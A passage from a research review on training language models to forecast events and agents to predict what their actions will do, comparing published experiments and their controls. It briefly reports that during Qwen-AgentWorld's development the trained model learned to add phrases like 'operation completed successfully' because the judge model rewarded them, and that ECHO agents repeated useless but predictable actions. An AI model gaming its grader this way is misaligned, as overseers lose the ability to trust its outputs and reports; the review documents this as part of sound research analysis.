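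The improvement in calibration may have little to do with training on future events. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer questions that did not involve forecasting and to state their confidence. They used the same adapted Brier score as the reward, without the added point for accuracy. Calibration improved substantially both on questions like the training questions and on out-of-distribution ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, made calibration worse. In the version published in 2026, Damani and colleagues report no loss in accuracy on either kind of question.

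If a question is not a forecast, the model's pretraining text may contain the answer. Training on such questions still improved calibration, and the improvement transferred, so the simplest explanation for the OpenForesight result is the reward. A model that loses points for being confidently wrong learns to express doubt, whatever the questions are about. Forecasting questions could still help, because the model can't remember the answers to many of them. Neither group tested this by using the same reward on both kinds of question.

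Training on forecasts does not guarantee good calibration either. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that models fine-tuned for forecasting can be accurate yet poorly calibrated. The paper describes small programs, called probes, trained to read probabilities from the internal activity of another forecasting model with 8 billion weights. On OpenForesight questions, the probes were substantially better calibrated.

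### Writing the question before the event

Researchers usually train and test forecasting models on events that have already happened, and this has led to false conclusions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of reports, mostly from 2024, that language models had nearly matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters. Later analyses found that some of these studies had too few questions to support their conclusions. Others used events whose outcomes were known before the model's training data ended, or let the model find articles written after the event.

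Outcomes also give a noisy training signal, because a single outcome can give the worse forecast a better score. On a yes/no question, the usual Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If an event with a 10% chance happens, a forecaster who correctly said 10% scores 0.81, while one who wrongly said 60% scores 0.16. Over many events with a 10% chance, the first forecaster does better, averaging 0.09 against 0.34. Lee and colleagues add that similar events are rare, which makes this noise harder to average out.

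In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues avoid some of these problems by generating yes/no questions only from news articles published up to a given date. The question generator has no access to later news, so it can't include hints about the answer in the questions the way DeepSeek-V3 did. They trained Qwen3-32B for 160 steps of 32 questions each, which is one pass through the 5,120 training questions, so the model never saw a question again after being trained on its outcome. This setup fits the definition of prediction before the outcome better than OpenForesight does.

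The test used 500 later questions made in the same way and 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. On the Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 after training. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than that. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 0.217 to 0.104. On the questions made in the same way, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198. The trained model did better than Qwen3-235B, which scored 0.211 and 0.226 on the two sets.

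The 500 questions test the model only on later events of the same kind. The Metaculus questions also test it under different conditions, because people chose their topics and wording. The improvement on both sets is good evidence that the model learned more than how to handle one style of question. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement about events and how much from stating more sensible probabilities. The researchers compared the trained model with the median of seven forecasts by the untrained model, but that median did only slightly better than a single forecast on one set and slightly worse on the other. It would also be useful to compare the trained model with the untrained model's forecasts after adjusting them with a fixed formula, such as one that moves every probability towards 50%.

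In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models only on events that had not yet happened, whereas Turtel and colleagues used events that had already resolved. Each evening, their system collected 500 yes/no questions about the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas would be 84–85°F. Three models with 3 to 8 billion weights searched the web and stated probabilities. Leakage was hardly possible, because nobody yet knew the outcomes. The system looked up the outcomes the following evening and used them to update the weights. In a five-day check, about 36% of questions had no available outcome by then, and the system discarded them.

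After eight days, the models were generally more accurate and better calibrated on a shared set of 500 questions. Han and colleagues then tested them for five days on a mix of yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions with up to 26 options, and numerical predictions, such as the price of pigs in China. All three models did better overall than their untrained versions, although they had trained only on yes/no questions. This tests altered conditions, since the models were still forecasting events about a day ahead.

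Chandak and colleagues found much less transfer between formats. A likely reason is that Han and colleagues' models also practised searching, which helps with questions in any format. Those models could also read prediction-market odds while searching, and a model that learned to find and repeat the odds would improve on many kinds of question without getting better at forecasting. Han and colleagues say that how these odds affect the models still needs study. Their training also gave the lowest possible reward to any attempt without a valid probability, so some of the improvement may come from following instructions more reliably.

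### Learning to search as well as forecast

To train a model to search without letting it see later news, researchers need to recreate what was available on each date. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment built for this from 18.8 million dated news articles and 1,568 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. An agent returns to the same question on several dates, and each time it can search only articles from that date or earlier. The prompt does not include market odds.

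Ye, Zhang and colleagues used this environment to train AlphaBet, an agent based on GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 events that all came after that model's release in July 2025. The agent forecast each event on about four dates, and each forecast received a Brier score based on the final outcome. This score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it can exceed 1. On Polymarket events from March to May 2026, the agent's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. On FutureX, a forecasting benchmark from other researchers, its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. The Polymarket test covers later events of the same kind as those in training, while FutureX also differs modestly in its questions and answer format.

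Training on forecasts from several dates per event worked better than training on one date per event, which reached only 0.668 on the Polymarket questions. The advantage was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before the market settled, and fell to 0.017 in the last three days. The version with several dates also had almost four times as many different situations to learn from, so the benefit may come from variety rather than from following each event over time.

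The researchers then separated the benefit of better searching from that of better forecasting. They saved the articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had found and gave both sets to both models. The untrained model's Brier score improved from 0.702 with its own articles to 0.686 with AlphaBet's, while AlphaBet scored 0.642 with the untrained model's articles. Most of AlphaBet's gain therefore came from how it used the articles. Its searching also helped two models that had taken no part in the training, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which forecast slightly better from its articles.

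With no articles, the untrained model scored 0.801 and AlphaBet scored 0.765. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771, so the untrained model was overconfident, and training brought its score close to that of an even guess. As with OpenForesight, part of the improvement seems to come from learning when to be unsure. But AlphaBet's lead over the untrained model was larger when both had articles, which suggests that it also learned to use evidence better.

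Ye, Zhang and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies news extracts in the prompt, but tested it on questions where it had to find information itself. Its Brier score was worse than the untrained model's on the Polymarket questions (0.765 compared with 0.731) but better on FutureX (0.583 compared with 0.612). It also made fewer searches and other tool calls, 8.3 per forecast compared with 12.4. The margins of error for the Brier scores overlap on both sets of questions, so these results are only suggestive. They fit the worry that a model trained on evidence it was given may lose some of its advantage when it has to find the evidence.

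A model can also get better at forecasting later events without any reward based on outcomes. Ye, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights to imitate the searches, reasoning and forecasts of one with 235 billion. On later events, the smaller model's Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.924 to 0.749, and its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%. Its forecasts went from much worse than an even guess to slightly better than one. So better forecasts of later events don't by themselves show that a model benefited from predicting and then being corrected by the outcome.

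### How AI forecasters compare with people

Ye, Wang and colleagues also tested 12 general-purpose models in Forecast-Dojo on the events from March to May 2026. All 12 forecast better when they could search, but all did worse than the market's odds. The best Brier score was 0.546, from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.498 for the market. People who bet on Polymarket can use information that isn't in the news archive, so the market had an advantage unrelated to judgement.

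Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

This is very fast progress at forecasting, but every question in the comparison was a forecast, so it doesn't show that learning to forecast makes a model better at anything else. It also doesn't show how the systems got so good. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark from 2024 in which models' forecasting scores correlated closely with both their ratings as chatbots and the amount of computation used to pretrain them. Better general models are better forecasters, so AI systems could have caught up with the professionals without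 any forecasting-based training.

The claim that forecasting practice leads to better advice needs evidence from models trained on forecasts and then tested on decisions. The Metaculus comparison ranks finished systems built by different people, so it can't separate the effect of forecasting practice from the effects of their other differences.

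## Training language agents to predict what their actions will do

Unlike a forecasting model, an agent that operates a website or a computer terminal causes the outcomes it predicts and sees them within moments. Researchers can therefore collect hundreds of thousands of outcomes without waiting for news. Agents trained to predict these outcomes usually complete more tasks than agents trained only to copy experts or only to earn rewards, including in some unfamiliar conditions. But in the experiment that comes closest to testing whether predicting outcomes before seeing them helps in new situations, hindsight training worked about as well as training to predict.

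### Learning from actions the expert didn't take

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues start with recordings of expert behaviour. They divide each recording into pairs of a state s, which is what the agent can see, and the action a that the expert took there. As in the flight-booking example, they also try other actions at each state and train the agent to predict the state s′ that follows each one, using the loss

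prediction loss = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text of the next state. The sum includes the results of the expert's own actions. After one pass through these examples, the agent trains on the expert's actions in the usual way, with the loss −Σ log p(a | s). Both stages adjust the same weights, so what the agent learns from predicting can affect how it acts.

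One of the benchmarks, ALFWorld, simulates a household in text. In one example, the agent has to put two books on a bed and is standing at a desk with three books on it. The expert picks up a book. If the agent examines the desk instead, the simulator prints "Nothing happens." For each of 21,031 expert states, the researchers tried eight other permitted actions, chosen at random, which gave them 189,279 examples for the prediction stage.

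The model predicts the next state one token at a time, with the correct earlier tokens as input. Predicting the word "Nothing" requires predicting whether the action will have any effect. After that word, the model can predict the rest of the sentence without any information about the house. Similarly, it can predict much of a long web page from the top of the page, which teaches it little about the action.

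The model sometimes predicts text that summarizes or comments on a result instead of the environment's actual output. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it predicts a summary of the next page, and on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions by searching, it predicts a summary of the search results. On TravelPlanner, which asks for an itinerary within a budget, the text in one example gives the remaining money and adds "Good start!" On BFCLv3, which tests the use of software tools over several steps, the text in one example describes most of the alternative commands as unable to help with the user's task. Learning to predict that description is close to learning which actions are good, so some of the gain on these benchmarks may come from advice in the training text rather than knowledge of the environment.

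Zhang and colleagues' second method, self-reflection, is a form of hindsight training. A language model sees the expert's action, some alternatives and the state that followed each of them, then writes an explanation c of why the expert's choice was better. The agent trains to produce both the explanation and the expert's action from the state alone:

reflection loss = −Σ log p(c, a | s)

For example, if a shopper has a $20 limit, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt is over budget while a $15 blue one is within it. Both methods use the results of actions the expert didn't take, but only the prediction method has the agent predict each result before seeing it.

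### Results in unfamiliar conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on eight benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks have out-of-distribution versions, which change the conditions of a familiar kind of task. ALFWorld's version uses rooms that don't appear in training, and SearchQA's uses questions from collections the agent didn't train on. BFCLv3's version removes a tool the agent needs, leaves a necessary detail out of the request, or mixes the useful information with irrelevant data.

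| Benchmark | Model | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.2-3B | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| BFCLv3 | Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| BFCLv3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.3 |
| BFCLv3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
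| SearchQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| SearchQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

The ALFWorld and BFCLv3 figures are percentages of tasks completed. The SearchQA figures measure how closely the agent's answers match the correct ones.

Agents that practised prediction did better than those trained only by imitation in all nine comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.9 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on BFCLv3, to 14.8 points, for the same model on ALFWorld. The 0.9-point gain came entirely from tasks with a missing tool, where the success rate rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. The BFCLv3 scores are consistent with 75 tasks of each kind, which would mean the agent completed three missing-tool tasks instead of one.

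On these three benchmarks, the average gain over imitation was 3.5 points in familiar conditions and 4.8 in unfamiliar ones. But the gain was larger in unfamiliar conditions in only five of the nine comparisons. Without the Llama-3.1-8B result on ALFWorld, the averages are 3.3 and 3.6, so the evidence for a larger benefit in new situations depends mostly on that result.

Self-reflection also did better than imitation in all nine comparisons. It did better than prediction in five of them, worse in three and equally well in one. Its average gain in unfamiliar conditions was 4.6 points, compared with 4.8 for prediction. These results don't show a clear advantage for prediction, though we would expect one if, as Peng and colleagues argue, reasoning written with the answer in view works worst on out-of-distribution problems.

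### Prediction compared with hindsight

The familiar versions of all eight benchmarks give a broader comparison. These are averages over the same three models:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 78.9 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| ScienceWorld | Simulated experiments | 53.4 | 57.3 | 60.7 |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 17.8 | 25.2 | 32.0 |
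| BFCLv3 | Using software tools | 21.3 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Tau-Bench | Customer service | 31.4 | 35.2 | 36.6 |
| SearchQA | Answering by searching | 39.6 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| WebShop | Shopping online | 46.9 | 58.3 | 57.7 |
| WebArena-Lite | Using several kinds of website | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.3 |

On average, self-reflection did better on five benchmarks and prediction on three. Prediction's leads were all less than one point. Self-reflection's largest lead was on TravelPlanner, where it did better with every model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake involved. Predicting that a flight will leave $1,226 in the budget is easy, but a good itinerary also has to satisfy rules about hotels, restaurants and the journey home, which self-reflection's explanations discuss directly. The researchers think prediction helps most where the environment responds consistently to actions, as WebShop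 does.

Some of the averages combine very different results from different models. On WebShop, prediction scored 7.5 points higher than self-reflection with Llama-3.2-3B but 6.0 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B. Self-reflection's lead on ScienceWorld comes almost entirely from Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 68.0 with self-reflection and 57.0 with prediction.

Comparing prediction with self-reflection tests the claim better than comparing it with imitation, but the two methods differ in more than when the agent sees the outcome. Self-reflection gives the agent practice at reasoning before it acts, which the prediction stage doesn't. The prediction stage also used more alternative actions, with eight per state on ALFWorld compared with at most three for self-reflection. Prediction generally improved as the number of alternatives increased, while self-reflection worked best with about two to four. These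 differences could hide an advantage from predicting first, or there may be no such advantage.

The comparison with imitation has a similar problem, because on ALFWorld the prediction method has nine times as many examples of how the house responds. Zhang and colleagues say they gave both methods the same total number of weight updates, but the published figures for ALFWorld don't seem to match. One pass through the 189,279 prediction examples in batches of 16 takes about 11,800 updates, while two passes through the expert data take about 2,600. Either the prediction stage used only part of its data, or the prediction method got more training than imitation did.

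Two other comparisons, both with Llama-3.1-8B, help show whether the outcomes themselves are useful. The researchers had a model write reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what any action led to. Training on these reasons lowered the score from 47.3 to 25.0 on WebShop and from 80.5 to 74.2 on ALFWorld. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reasons contained invented facts. Self-reflection raised both scores, so basing the explanations on real results seems to matter a great deal. That supports giving agents information about outcomes, but in self-reflection the model saw the outcomes before explaining them.

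In the other comparison, the agent learned to prefer the expert's actions to the alternatives without seeing the results of either. It scored 53.1 on WebShop, compared with 58.6 for prediction, so knowing which actions the expert hadn't chosen was enough to get about half of prediction's gain over imitation. This preference training was unstable, and the researchers report the best score from before it broke down, so a better version might score higher.

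The benefits of both methods lasted through later reinforcement learning. After the same further training on WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.5 when it started from imitation, 91.4 from prediction and 89.8 from self-reflection.

### Training on prediction alone

Zhang and colleagues always followed prediction training with training on expert actions. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) tested a model straight after prediction training. They started from an internal version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, which had already learned to follow instructions but had no special training in predicting environments. In each exercise, the model received the record of an interaction up to an agent's latest action, reasoned about it without using tools, and wrote a single prediction of what the environment would return.

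The exercises covered seven domains: calls to software tools, web search, computer terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. A separate language model acted as judge, comparing each prediction with the real response and marking it from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The reward combined these marks with automatic checks, where available, at a ratio of nine to one. The checks were partly meant to prevent cheating. During development, the model being trained had learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions because the judge gave them higher marks.

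This method fits the definition of prediction before the outcome better than Zhang and colleagues' does, because the model writes its whole prediction before any part of the real response can correct it. But some prompts give the model information about the outcome. In the search exercises, the prompt includes the answer the recorded agent was looking for, with an instruction not to reveal it. Some terminal prompts specify what the output should be. The researchers included this information because they also wanted to build a simulator that follows instructions.

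The Qwen Team then tested the model as an agent using tools over many steps. Its scores rose on all seven benchmarks. Four of them test domains that the exercises had covered. On one of these, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets tasks in a computer terminal, success rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The gains were larger on the three benchmarks that the team describes as outside the training domains. Scores rose by 11.3 points on Claw-Eval, 9.7 on QwenClawBench and 9.0 on BFCL v4. The first two test general digital assistants, and the third is a later version of the tool-use benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used.

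The gain on BFCL v4 was very uneven:

| Part of BFCL v4 | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 67.5 | 83.0 | 15.5 |
| Tool use over several turns | 47.3 | 60.4 | 13.1 |
| Memory | 54.2 | 60.7 | 6.5 |
| Single-turn calls, designers' questions | 78.2 | 80.6 | 2.4 |
| Avoiding made-up or irrelevant calls | 82.3 | 84.4 | 2.1 |
| Single-turn calls, users' questions | 77.3 | 79.1 | 1.9 |
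| Overall | 62.3 | 71.3 | 9.0 |

The overall scores match weights of 30% for multi-turn tool use, 20% each for web search and memory, and 10% for each of the other parts. With these weights, web search and multi-turn tool use account for about 7 of the 9 points.

Two of the seven training domains were web search and calls to software tools. The Qwen Team says the training contained no function-calling data, but function calls and tool calls are very similar, so BFCL v4 is a new benchmark in a partly familiar domain. The task changed much more clearly, because the model had practised only writing the environment's responses and the test required it to choose actions. Judged by how much the task changed, this is stronger evidence of transfer than any of the forecasting experiments provide.

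### Did better predictions cause the gain?

The Qwen Team also picked out the steps in the agent's written reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0 where the agent stated what the environment would do next, and checked each statement against what happened. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it.

One task was to set up a mail server so that messages to a certain address would reach a mailing-list program. Both versions of the agent configured a delivery route, and both got an unknown-recipient error. The original version predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the route until it ran out of time. The trained version predicted that the server would check the recipient first. It added the address to the list of known recipients, and the task succeeded.

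In this example, a better prediction clearly led to a better action. The agent made the prediction while working on the task, so prediction training may help partly by improving how the agent plans. But the overall figures can't show how often this happens. The two versions took different actions and stated predictions at different steps, so their percentages aren't based on the same questions. An agent that got better at reasoning in general would also predict more accurately and complete more tasks.

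The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers compared the trained model only with its starting point. They didn't give another copy of the starting model the same amount of reinforcement learning on a different target, such as mathematics problems. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning to predict environments and how much from learning to reason more carefully.

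Other experiments in *Qwen-AgentWorld* show why this control is needed. On WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting information from the web, prediction training raised the model's score from 33.4 to 46.2. Reinforcement learning on actual searches, from the same starting model, raised it to 45.6 with a live search engine and to 50.3 with a simulated one. Prediction training therefore helped about as much as training with a live engine, even though it included no practice at searching, but the amounts of training may have differed. The starting model also had a lot of room to improve, and different kinds of reinforcement learning could raise its score. Extra training doesn't always help, though. On another benchmark, Tool Decathlon, reinforcement learning in a simulator without detailed instructions slightly lowered the score.

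The researchers also trained a model to predict only terminal output. Its predictions improved by 14.2 points in terminals, 11.8 in web search, 11.5 in software engineering and 5.0 for tool calls. The gains outside terminals appeared within the first ten training steps. The researchers interpret the results as a sign that the model gained general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. But a model is unlikely to learn much about search engines from ten batches of terminal output, so it may have learned mainly how to approach the prediction task and what the judge rewards.

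### Combining prediction with rewards

An agent doesn't need a separate stage to practise prediction. When it learns by reinforcement, each attempt already contains its actions and the environment's responses. Standard training uses only the actions and the final reward. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added the terminal's responses to the training of agents that work in a computer terminal:

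total loss = GRPO loss + 0.05 × prediction loss

This is particularly useful when the agent usually fails. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, but those attempts still contain error messages, lists of files and test results that the agent can learn to predict.

This comparison isolates the effect of prediction better than the Qwen Team's because both groups of agents learn from rewards and differ only in whether they also learn to predict the terminal's output. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate of a model with 8 billion weights rose with prediction training from 2.70% (12 of 445 attempts) to 5.17% (23 of 445). For a model of the same size that had first learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, the rate barely changed, from 7.64% to 7.87%. Prediction may have taught the first model some of what the second had already learned from the demonstrations.

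Shrivastava and colleagues also continued training their best 8-billion-weight agent on prediction alone, without rewards. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points, from about 11%, on unfamiliar tasks that involved writing Python scripts. It fell by 3.9 points on another unfamiliar set, which required more work with files, settings and running programs. The researchers suggest that Python errors often show directly what needs fixing, while the output in the second set gives less information about what to do next. Both figures are the best changes during the extra training, so they may overstate the method's reliability. For the unfamiliar tasks, the researchers also had to remove attempts with badly formed commands, because otherwise the agent could learn mostly to predict its own mistakes.

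Giving prediction more weight can do harm. When Shrivastava and colleagues used a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.05, some agents repeated actions whose results were easy to predict but useless for the task. An agent that chooses its own actions can reduce its prediction loss by learning more about the environment or by taking actions with predictable results.

Random details in the environment's responses cause another problem. An online shop's page contains product names and codes that no agent could predict from its action, and the usual logarithmic loss produces the largest gradients on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* replaces the loss −log p with 1 − p. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1%, the gradient on that token's logit is 0.99 under the first loss and about 0.01 under the second,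 so an unpredictable product code has little influence on training. The method also ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently, and gives prediction more weight on tasks where the agent is doing badly.

Adding this to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's success rate on ALFWorld from 70.0% to 77.9%. With a larger model and a stronger form of reinforcement learning, the rate rose only from 90.8% to 91.8%. As in *ECHO*, the gain was smaller when the agent was already fairly good. An extra loss can also change training in ways unrelated to the content of the predictions, so Che and colleagues also tested agents on false outcomes.

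### Predicting whether an action helps

An accurate prediction of the next page may not show whether an action was a good idea. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from household tasks. Opening a cabinet can produce a long list of objects irrelevant to the goal. Heating a mug may produce only a short confirmation, but it can be essential if the task requires a hot mug. A loss that counts every word would give far more weight to the list of objects than to the confirmation.

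Gao and colleagues used two separate models to help an agent choose between actions on ALFWorld, without changing the agent's own weights. One model predicted what would follow each action, and the other estimated the agent's chance of success from there. The agent completed 56.9% of tasks when it took the most common of four proposed actions at each step, and 66.4% when it took the action with the best predicted result. Using the real results instead of predictions raised this to 70.4%. A prediction model with no training on ALFWorld still gave 61.7%, so about half of the benefit didn't depend on learning to predict this environment.

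The trained prediction model was exactly right on 99.7% of responses that followed from what the agent had already seen, but on only 26% of those that revealed new objects. This suggests that an agent could learn that opening a drawer reveals what is inside and apply that in an unfamiliar house, but would still have to look in each drawer to find out what it contains.

The researchers also used the estimated chances of success to train the agent, so it no longer needed the other two models when it acted. The agent benefited from predictions without learning to make them itself. With a similar amount of real interaction, it completed 87.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 63.5% for standard reinforcement learning.

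An agent can also predict its success directly. In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design molecules with several desirable properties. Before sending a molecule for evaluation, the agent had to predict the molecule's score on each property and overall. After 3,000 evaluations, the best molecules scored 4.329 on average when agents made these predictions, and 4.071 when agents used the same tools without predicting.

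Neither of these agents had any extra training, so the difference came from making a prediction during the search and then seeing the real scores. This is a form of planning, which is separate from the claim about training. When Li and colleagues added reinforcement learning that rewarded both good molecules and accurate predictions, the average rose by another 0.056 to 4.385. This gain is smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment provides little evidence that training the agent to predict made it better at designing molecules.

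## Training agents on the wrong outcomes as a control

Che and colleagues repeated one kind of prediction training with wrong outcomes to find out how much of an agent's improvement comes from extra training alone. On household tasks, agents trained on the wrong outcomes kept about 89% of the improvement, and agents rewarded by coin flips kept about 73%. Most of the improvement in this experiment came from the training process, not from learning what actions do.

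### Rewarding accurate predictions

The method they tested comes from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). An agent first attempts tasks on its own, which produces records of what it saw, what it did and what the environment returned. In training, the model receives the history and an action, reasons in writing, and predicts the next observation. A separate embedding model turns the prediction and the real observation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is 1 if the two lists are similar enough and 0 otherwise. The model trains on these rewards with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

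Comparing meanings suits outcomes that no agent could predict word for word. In one example from ALFWorld, the simulated household, the trained model predicted that the agent would find a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork on the countertop it was about to visit. The countertop held two butter knives, two forks, a spoon, a mug and several other things. The prediction got the details wrong but the kind of objects right, which is about as much as the agent could have known.

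The method uses no expert demonstrations and no information about whether the agent completed its task, but Yu and colleagues report that it raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, and Qwen3-8B's on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, from 31.9% to 38.8%. Annotators who didn't know which model had written each prediction judged 11% of the ALFWorld predictions correct before training and 67% after.

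The researchers also trained agents with ordinary rewards for completing tasks, with and without prediction training first. These are the success rates on ALFWorld, in percent:

| Training | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| Prediction | 34.4 | 29.2 |
| Task rewards | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Prediction, then task rewards | 86.7 | 90.1 |

Agents that practised prediction before receiving task rewards scored 4.6 points higher in familiar rooms and 10.9 points higher in unfamiliar ones. We would expect this pattern if prediction helped with new situations in particular, and the gain in unfamiliar rooms is well outside the variation between runs.

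The benefit did not extend to new domains. Yu and colleagues tested the ALFWorld-trained model on six benchmarks of general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, science and coding, and it improved on none of them. Its score on mathematics problems stayed at 75.4%, and its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 32.8% to 28.8%.

How the model learned from the outcomes also mattered. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same true outcomes, but had it reproduce each observation word for word without reasoning first. Its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 13.0% to 2.8%.

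### Replacing the true outcomes

Che and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 recorded steps from ALFWorld. All three received the same prompts, wrote predictions, and trained for the same number of steps with the same settings, but their rewards differed. The first copy was rewarded for matching the true next observation. The second was rewarded for matching a real observation from a different step, so after opening a fridge it might have to match the text for arriving at a desk. For the third copy, a coin flip decided each reward.

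The researchers then had each agent attempt every task 64 times, with a list of the currently possible actions in the prompt. They report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@64, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in 64 attempts. The two can differ greatly. An agent with a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%, while an agent that always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others scores 5% on both.

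| Basis of the reward | Correct predictions (%) | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Share of pass@1 gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | – |
| True outcomes | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 100% |
| Wrong outcomes | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 89% |
| Coin flips | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 73% |

Training on true outcomes raised pass@1 by 25.82 percentage points, compared with 23.07 points for wrong outcomes and 18.93 for coin flips.

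The agent trained on wrong outcomes became much worse at predicting, yet it succeeded three times as often as the untrained agent, so better predictions can't explain its improvement. The coin-flip result is less clear. That agent's predictions improved by 7 points, even though its rewards contained no information about them, so some of its gain could have come from predicting better.

Training on true outcomes helped mainly when the agent had only one attempt at each task. Its pass@1 was 2.75 points higher than with wrong outcomes and 6.89 points higher than with coin flips. The lead over wrong outcomes disappeared with eight attempts per task, and after 64 attempts the coin-flip agent had solved the most tasks. Training on true outcomes therefore seems to have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally, without increasing the range of tasks it could solve.

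The wrong outcomes still carried information, because each was a real ALFWorld message. An agent rewarded for matching them could learn what such messages usually look like, but not which action leads to which message. To test whether the rewards worked as feedback, Che and colleagues scored each group of eight predictions as usual and then shuffled the scores within the group. Shuffling lowered pass@1 from 37.30% to 28.43% with true outcomes, and from 34.55% to 31.72% with wrong ones.

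The first of these comparisons probably best measures how much correction by the true outcome contributes, because it keeps the outcomes and changes only which prediction gets which score. That correction added about 9 points, but the agent with shuffled scores kept about 66% of the original gain.

### Results in other settings

The order of the agents changed when the researchers removed the list of possible actions, so that the agent had to write each command itself:

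| Basis of the reward | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Steps with no valid action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.02 | 1.09 | 98.38 |
| True outcomes | 8.95 | 52.92 | 65.32 |
| Wrong outcomes | 14.52 | 70.80 | 49.61 |
| Coin flips | 14.34 | 74.09 | 55.73 |

The agent trained on true outcomes now did worst of the three trained agents on both measures. The untrained agent almost never wrote a command the simulator could carry out, so this version of the test depends heavily on writing valid commands. It isn't clear why training on true outcomes helped less with writing them than training on wrong outcomes did.

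On ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, the agents also had no list and rarely succeeded. Pass@1 was 0.73% without training, 1.65% with true outcomes, 1.14% with wrong outcomes and 1.25% with coin flips. Training on wrong outcomes produced only about 45% of the gain from true outcomes, and coin flips about 57%, so the true outcomes mattered more here than on ALFWorld. But the agent trained on true outcomes again had the lowest pass@64 of the trained agents. It solved 23 of 200 tasks at least once, compared with 29 for wrong outcomes, 32 for coin flips and 19 for the untrained agent. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion either way.

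On ScienceWorld, the agents' prediction accuracy differed far more than their success rates. The agent trained on true outcomes predicted correctly 71.67% of the time, compared with 10.08% for the agent trained on wrong ones. The agent trained on true outcomes had evidently learned a lot about what its actions do, but it still failed at nearly every task.

The pattern is not specific to GRPO, because it also appeared when the researchers used self-distillation, a form of training without rewards. A fixed copy of the model, the teacher, sees the next observation, and the student has to predict that observation without seeing it. Training moves the student's probability for each word of its prediction towards the teacher's. With the action list, pass@1 on ALFWorld reached 29.29% when the teacher saw true observations and 26.69% when it saw wrong ones, so wrong observations produced about 85%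 of the gain that true ones did.

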